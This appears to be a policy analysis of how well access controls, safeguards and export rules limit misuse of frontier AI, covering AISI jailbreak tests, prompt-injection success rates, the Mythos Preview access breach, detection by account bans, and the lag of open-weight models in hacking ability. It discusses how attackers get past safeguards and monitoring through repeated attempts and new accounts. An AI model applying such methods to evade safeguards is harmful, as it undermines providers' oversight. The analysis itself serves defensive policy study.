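Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a capable misuser could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, for which it could browse the web, and on security challenges for hacking.

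Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over the best ones already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses, because it measures the version a misuser would want. It has two weaknesses. The tests could use only the methods available in 2025, but the weights will still be around when people have better methods. And the comparison with existing open models uses the baseline that can hide a gradual rise in risk. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem as long as the "High" threshold doesn't change.

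### How strong a hosted model's safeguards are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, has measured how much work it takes to defeat a hosted model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

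That is about a fortyfold increase. Seven hours of expert work is a minor obstacle for a state but a serious one for an opportunist, who isn't an expert and would probably need much longer. The comparison covers only two models and the subject that developers guard most closely, so it doesn't show that safeguards improved everywhere.

Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injections as inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. They report that attackers still succeed about half the time if they get ten tries, although the success rates that developers report have been falling slightly. One public competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. If the tries were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success, but an attacker with thirty tries would succeed nearly nine times out of ten. A safeguard that looks strong against one attempt can be weak against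 an attacker who keeps trying, unless the host notices the failed attempts and acts on them.

Providers layer safeguards, so a request has to get past the model's training, a filter on the question and another on the answer. If each of the three layers independently stopped 90% of harmful requests, one in a thousand would get through. In practice the layers tend to fail on the same unusual requests, so more probably get through. Bengio and colleagues say that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

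### Detection after the harm has begun

Some controls block misuse before the model helps, while others detect it afterwards and lead to a ban. Company reports on misuse mostly describe the second kind. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The company detected the campaign in mid-September, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts and warned affected organisations.

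Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing, ban their accounts and tell the victims. It could have done none of this if the attackers had been running downloaded weights. But the bans came too late for the organisations already breached, and the people behind a banned account can apply again under another name or turn to another model.

Monitoring works better against long projects than short ones. Suppose a provider has a 20% chance of catching a misuser each day. A misuser who needs one day of help escapes detection 80% of the time, one who needs ten days about 11%, and one who needs thirty days about 0.1%. Monitoring loses most of this advantage against long projects if the misuser can continue the work on a new account after each ban. A provider can make continuing harder by linking new accounts to old ones, which is easier with identity checks.

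False identities are a known weakness of ordinary accounts. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers. The developers wanted training data rather than help with an attack, but the case shows that organisations with money and staff could keep getting accounts they weren't entitled to. Vetted schemes require more evidence than ordinary sign-up, so these findings are little help in estimating how often people deceive them.

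Detecting misuse after the fact is a reasonable control for fraud or petty hacking, because it limits how much each misuser can do and lets the provider learn from the first cases. If a single success could start a pandemic, only prevention is adequate, and a report listing banned accounts offers little reassurance.

### The Mythos Preview breach

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group from a private Discord chat got into the model using the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. When Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cyber agency, didn't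 yet have the model.

No attack seems to have followed. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group built simple websites and similar harmless things. A source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the full scope as still unclear.

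David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was bound to happen. The model had gone to about 40 companies, and he thought thousands of people at them probably had access. For example, if 3,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95%. Giving access to fewer organisations helps, but the number of people with access, including contractors, matters more.

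Lindner also said that if a random online group got access, China already had it. This is a guess, and nobody has produced evidence for it. But a state would have had strong reasons to try, and would have kept its access more secret than the online group, which talked to a journalist.

The access control was breached on the first day, when the model was new and the company had every reason to be careful. The unauthorized access then continued for two weeks, despite whatever monitoring was in place. The monitoring failure is partly excusable, because filters that look for hacking would not flag someone building a website. A check for logins from unexpected people or places would have been more useful.

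As far as anyone has reported, however, the group never had the weights. It could use the model, but Anthropic could still cut off its access. In the terms of the worked example, the breach was leakage rather than theft, since it let in only a handful of curious people out of the many who might have wanted the model. If Anthropic had sent the 40 companies the weights instead, a similar lapse could have ended the restriction permanently, as one did for LLaMA.

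### Who gets through

Nobody has published leakage rates for the different kinds of misuser, so the table gives rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | Low leakage, unless somebody shares a working jailbreak | High once someone posts a copy without refusals that runs on cheap hardware | None, unless the thief shares the file or sells access |
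| Skilled criminals | Moderate; repeated attempts help, but long projects risk detection | Nearly complete | SL3 should stop most of them |
| States | High for short tasks | Complete | SL3 is not designed to stop them |

An average leakage rate can hide these differences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 would-be misusers, 90 are opportunists with a 2% chance of getting past the control, nine are skilled criminals with a 30% chance, and one is a state agency with an 80% chance. On average, 5.3 of them would get through, close to the 5% leakage in the worked example, but about two-thirds of those would be skilled criminals or the state agency. If skilled attackers do more damage, the control would prevent about 95% of cases but a much smaller share of the harm.

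This failure matters less because these attackers often have other ways to get what they want. Access controls on a hosted model probably achieve most by keeping out opportunists. An open-weight model loses that advantage as soon as a convenient copy with its refusals removed appears, unless the model is too large for opportunists to run. Even then, someone could offer it to them as a service.

### Measurements that would settle the question

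Independent tests of vetting would help most. Researchers have sent fictitious requests to sellers of shell companies and orders for suspicious DNA to laboratories, and in both cases vetting was weaker than the rules suggested. A government institute could test trusted access schemes in the same way, with the companies' consent, and publish the share of false applicants who were approved.

Larger tests can rule out lower rates of leakage. If a scheme approves none of 59 false applicants, its leakage is below 5% with 95% confidence, provided the applicants resemble real misusers. Showing that leakage is below 1% would take 299 refusals in a row, and the 0.1% needed in the earlier pandemic example would take nearly 3,000. A modest test could therefore show that a scheme is good enough for fraud or routine hacking, but not for a capability where one misuser is too many. Assurance would then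 have to come from other barriers.

Providers could also publish leakage rates, meaning the share of misusers they fail to catch, instead of counts of banned accounts. A provider that bans a thousand accounts may have caught nearly all misusers or only a tenth of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches, and the same method would work here. Suppose a provider's monitors find 80 misusers, an independent team finds 50 in the same records, and 40 appear on both lists. The team found half of the misusers that the monitors caught. If its 50 are also half of all misusers, the total is about 100, and about 10 escaped both searches. The estimate is too low if the best-hidden misusers escape everyone, but it is far more informative than a count of bans.

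The third gap is in the attribution of real attacks. The clearest evidence so far concerns images, where Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. There is less evidence about hacking. The House committees describe break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Citing public reports, they say the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes weights and also runs a hosted service, so we can't tell from the model's name alone whether the attacker used the published weights or the hosted service.

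If the attacker used DeepSeek's hosted service, the company could have detected the attack and might still have records of it. If the attacker used a downloaded copy, no provider could have intervened, and stricter checks at American companies would have made no difference. Investigators could routinely record which model an attacker used, whether it was hosted or downloaded, and whether someone had removed its safeguards. A few years of such records would show whether people turned away from hosted models give up or download a model instead.

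## How soon others can build the same capability, and what slows them

If a provider refuses someone access to a hosted model, that person can't download an equivalent until another developer has built one and published its weights. How long that takes depends on how quickly training gets cheaper, how many chips other developers can get, and how much they can learn from models already on the market.

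### Two effects of cheaper training

Better chips and algorithms keep making AI models cheaper to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two simultaneous effects of this. The access effect lets more developers afford a model of a given ability, and the performance effect gives every developer, including the richest, a better model for the same money. Rivals therefore reach the leader's old level while the leader moves on to a higher one.

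In the earlier example, the cost of a $100 million training run fell threefold a year, to about $11 million after two years. If the cost fell sixfold a year, it would be about $2.8 million after two years. The table shows how long developers with smaller budgets would have to wait.

| Budget for one training run | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
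| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

After two years, a leader still spending $100 million would get a model that would have cost $900 million at the start, or $3.6 billion at the faster rate.

Both rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate well. Pilz and colleagues cite figures that can be converted into annual rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Researchers have also estimated that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years and that the computation needed for image classification halves every nine months. Together, these estimates imply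 that the cost of training an image classifier falls about 3.6-fold a year.

These rates agree surprisingly well, but the data end in about 2022, most of them concern image recognition, and one is a company's claim about its own product. Small errors in the rate also compound, so after four years the $100 million run costs $1.2 million at the slower rate and $77,000 at the faster one. These prices cover only computing, not staff, data or failed experiments.

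The model assumes that every developer learns of better methods at the same time, so rivals will take longer than it predicts if leaders keep their methods secret. It also assumes that developers can use only the AI systems they train themselves, which stops being true once one of them publishes its weights. Someone with $100,000 then doesn't have to wait four or six years, because they can download the weights from the first well-funded rival to release them. The delay before people can misuse a capability therefore depends on how soon any developer releases it, rather than on how long a typical rival takes to build it.

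A leader's advantage also shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which classifiers did with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. Hacking could reach a similar ceiling for a particular target. Once a model can reliably break into a small, badly defended company, a better model is of little extra use to the attacker.

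### General measurements of the lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test favors the open-weight model when scores are close. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the estimated lag rose to six months.

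Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The increase from three months to four is too small to establish a trend, particularly since the choice of test alone changes the estimate by two months.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June 2026 that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, but the leading closed model already scored 60. The 3.4 months is how long ago a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's level, and the wait for an open-weight model that scores 60 could be shorter or longer.

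Estimates of this kind probably understate the lag. Edwards and Emberson point out that companies don't always release their best models, so an index of published scores can leave them out. Restricted access makes this worse, because companies are most likely to withhold the models that matter most for misuse.

Developers may also prepare their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though some of the difference may arise because outside hosts run open-weight models badly. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote itself, which models could not have seen in training.

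### The lag in hacking

For dangerous capabilities, the most careful published estimate is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 tasks, ranging from ones that a person with little security experience could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models from four months earlier.

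AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not tune the open-weight models for best performance.

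Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of the lag, dated 16 October: 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability. The tests differ from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't mean the lag had started to grow. If Epoch counts back from the model's announcement in August, GLM-5.3 was level with the leading models of January or February, before Claude Mythos Preview existed. That would be hard to reconcile with Lambert's view that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos.

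| What researchers compared | Period or date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Hacking tasks and simulated networks | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
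| Models that fit on home hardware, general ability | August 2025 | A year or less |

The last row, also from Epoch, matters most for opportunists, who may have to wait several months longer than a criminal group that can rent a server.

AISI warns that its estimate can't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever measured. In July, British and American government researchers ran the first test after those jumps, on Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

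The difference was larger in a test of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that let the attacker run any program, while Kimi K3 turned none. But only about three months had passed since April, less than the usual lag, so Kimi K3's failure doesn't show that the newest skills are harder to reproduce.

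### A test of a restricted model

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a report in *WIRED*, describes a November 2026 comparison by the evaluation company Vals AI that used two simulated break-ins. The restricted version of GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI offers through its trusted-access programme Daybreak, achieved 81% of the goals. An open-weight DeepSeek model, which anybody can download, achieved 73%.

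The two models differed most in the harder scenario, where they had to get into one company's network and use it to reach another's. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 goals, and DeepSeek achieved 21. The overall scores are averages of the two scenarios, according to the-geek.ru. If both counted equally, DeepSeek scored slightly higher in the easier one, with about 78% against 75%. So the restriction withheld almost no useful capability from someone attacking a single network of this kind, but withheld more from someone planning a longer operation.

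An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. Someone misusing the weaker model could make up for some failures by trying again, but retrying doesn't help with a step the model can't do. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, and if attempts are independent, ten more would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in made-up websites and GLM-5.3 found 86%. None of the five closed models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did better than GLM-5.3. The test didn't include Anthropic's models. Public versions of closed models often refuse some of this work, so their scores may reflect their safeguards as well as their skill.

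The Vals test also did not include GPT-6 Cyber, a newer security model that OpenAI had announced on 5 November for some Daybreak Red customers, so the gap between DeepSeek and the best restricted model may be wider than eight points.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers built in a path to the end and gave the model a foothold inside the network. A real company may have no such path, and its staff may notice an early, clumsy attempt and shut the attacker out. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in.

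It is also hard to tell why a model gets stuck. AISI notes that a model may stop because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The cause matters for the lag because a developer might fix poor planning by improving the software around the model, without retraining it.

Tests on real targets are rarer. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. The security company Tenzai won, and the article's summary credits Z.AI's open-weight models. This is good evidence that such models are useful outside a simulation, though only when professionals use them with their own tools. In Epoch's report of 29 October, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks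 for about $1,000 each.

### What rivals learn from a model on sale

Distillation can shorten the lag by letting a developer train its model on the outputs of another developer's stronger model. For programming tasks, the developer can run the code the stronger model writes and train only on what works. The developer still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but spends far less on finding out how to solve the problems.

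If a provider's safeguards make a public model refuse to write attacks, a rival has few attacks to copy. But the model will still solve ordinary programming problems, and if hacking ability follows from general coding skill, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview, those solutions also help the rival build a model that can hack.

Selling access to one model can therefore help a rival produce the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival publishes an equivalent model after six months if the developer sells its model widely, and after twelve months if only a few vetted partners can use it. As in the worked example, 100 people a year would misuse the capability, and 5% of them get past the access control. In the first year, wide sale leads to 2.5 cases before the rival publishes and 50 afterwards, while the narrow release leads to 5. Almost all of the extra cases come from the rival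 publishing earlier, with the help of customers who never asked for anything dangerous.

Blocking distillation thus restricts both access to the existing model and production of its successor. It affects only rivals who depend on distillation, and researchers disagree about how many do.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. This is the company's own count of its rivals' behaviour, as reported by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

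Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Both statements could be true, because a company can train on a rival's answers and still make most of its progress by other means. If Anthropic's detection is accurate, its number is evidence that somebody was collecting answers on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

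The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that distilled models look comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. Results for its successor, GLM-5.2, support both sides, since it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's hacking tasks but not on CAISI's private programming benchmark.

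### Chips: smuggling and rented computing

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to ship its best AI chips to China. Chinese developers have continued to publish strong models, but their lag might have been shorter without the controls. Critics take these models as proof that the controls failed, although the controls left developers two ways around them.

Smuggling was one way that chips reached China despite US export controls. The $160 million smuggling network that US authorities broke up could have moved about 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Nobody outside the trade knows how many such networks remain, so estimates of China's computing power are uncertain by an unknown amount.

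The other way was to rent Nvidia chips outside China. A Chinese company could, for example, pay a data centre in Malaysia to run its training. The US Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A new rule changed this on 19 November 2026. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use advanced chips covered by US rules to provide companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries with computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. Several data centres that share work count as one, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run among them. Centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

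The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on to forbidden users. Recipients with American owners are exempt if the supplier reports each month. By late November, Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to the *Financial Times*.

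At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, in roughly four months. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the level that GPT-4 was probably the first to pass, would take ten months. The limit therefore lets developers reproduce the models of a few years ago but would seriously slow work on a new flagship model. Because of the access effect, developers will be able to do more within the limit each year. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, then eighteen months from now 750 chips will do what takes 3,000 today.

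The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of it. The department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation, but Congress has not passed the bill.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the new rule and the American companies' action against distillation as a joint threat to Chinese developers. The Reuters report in The Business Times gives the most detailed account of their effects, based on unnamed people who know the companies. The table separates what these sources say has happened from what they expect.

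| Cause | Reported events | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked distillation | Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly for this reason; Moonshot's development slowed | None given |
| Chip limits | Moonshot stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe | GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later; Moonshot's gap between major models grows from 6 months to 12 or more; Kimi K4 arrives around mid-2027 |

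Blocked distillation explains more of the delays so far than the new rule does. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and the rule, which took effect on the 19th and gave existing suppliers 90 days' grace, can hardly explain why the model was late. Older chip controls may have contributed, but the sources don't mention them. The Information also reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. This is consistent with chip controls contributing to delays, but Moonshot declined to comment and the report doesn't establish why the deal ended.

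The forecasts depend on conditions that may not hold. Moonshot expects the longer interval only if it loses all its overseas computing, but the data centres it uses may still get licences. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, although one source says capacity in China can't make up the shortfall.

Moonshot and Z.AI were already adapting. According to one source, Moonshot began to distil Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Customer checks on DNA orders have the same weakness, since refusing an order achieves little if another supplier will fill it. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. If that is accurate, a chip shortage slows Z.AI less than one would expect from the number of chips it lacks.

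Even so, a delay of several months would be large compared with what developers choose voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In the worked example, if the original developer's access control leaks 5%, each extra month before a rival publishes prevents about eight cases, and six months would prevent nearly 48. But a delay prevents these cases only if the delayed company would otherwise have published first, so delaying Kimi K4 would prevent none if DeepSeek released an equally capable model on schedule.

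### What 2027 could settle

If the lag in hacking ability, measured on the same private tests, grows well beyond 4 to 7 months during 2027, production controls on chips and distillation will have passed their most important test so far. If the lag stays the same, the controls will have burdened Chinese companies without giving anyone else much more time.

The lag alone can be a misleading measure of how fast capabilities spread, because it also depends on how fast the leaders improve. If American companies pause their training, the lag may shrink even though open-weight models improve no faster. Checking when open-weight models reach a fixed target avoids this problem. By July 2026, the leading American models could turn about half of the 41 Chrome flaws into complete attacks. With a lag of seven months, an open-weight model should be able to do the same by February 2027. If none can by the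 end of 2027, something has slowed the spread of that skill.

Working out what slowed it will be harder, because the chip rule and the action against distillation came close together. It may help that the two measures affect companies differently. Moonshot prefers to rent its chips abroad, so the chip rule should hurt it more than it hurts companies that own theirs. If Moonshot falls behind while those companies keep pace, the chip rule is the likelier cause. Blocked distillation is likelier if the developers that fall behind are those that relied on American models' answers, wherever their chips are.

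The answer may also differ between capabilities. AISI cautions that its results for hacking are not evidence about other fields, and some dangerous biology models need very little computation. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations to train. A single H100 at half speed could do that in under two and a half days. Limits on large data centres would not delay such a model, and its developer would not need to distil anyone else's.
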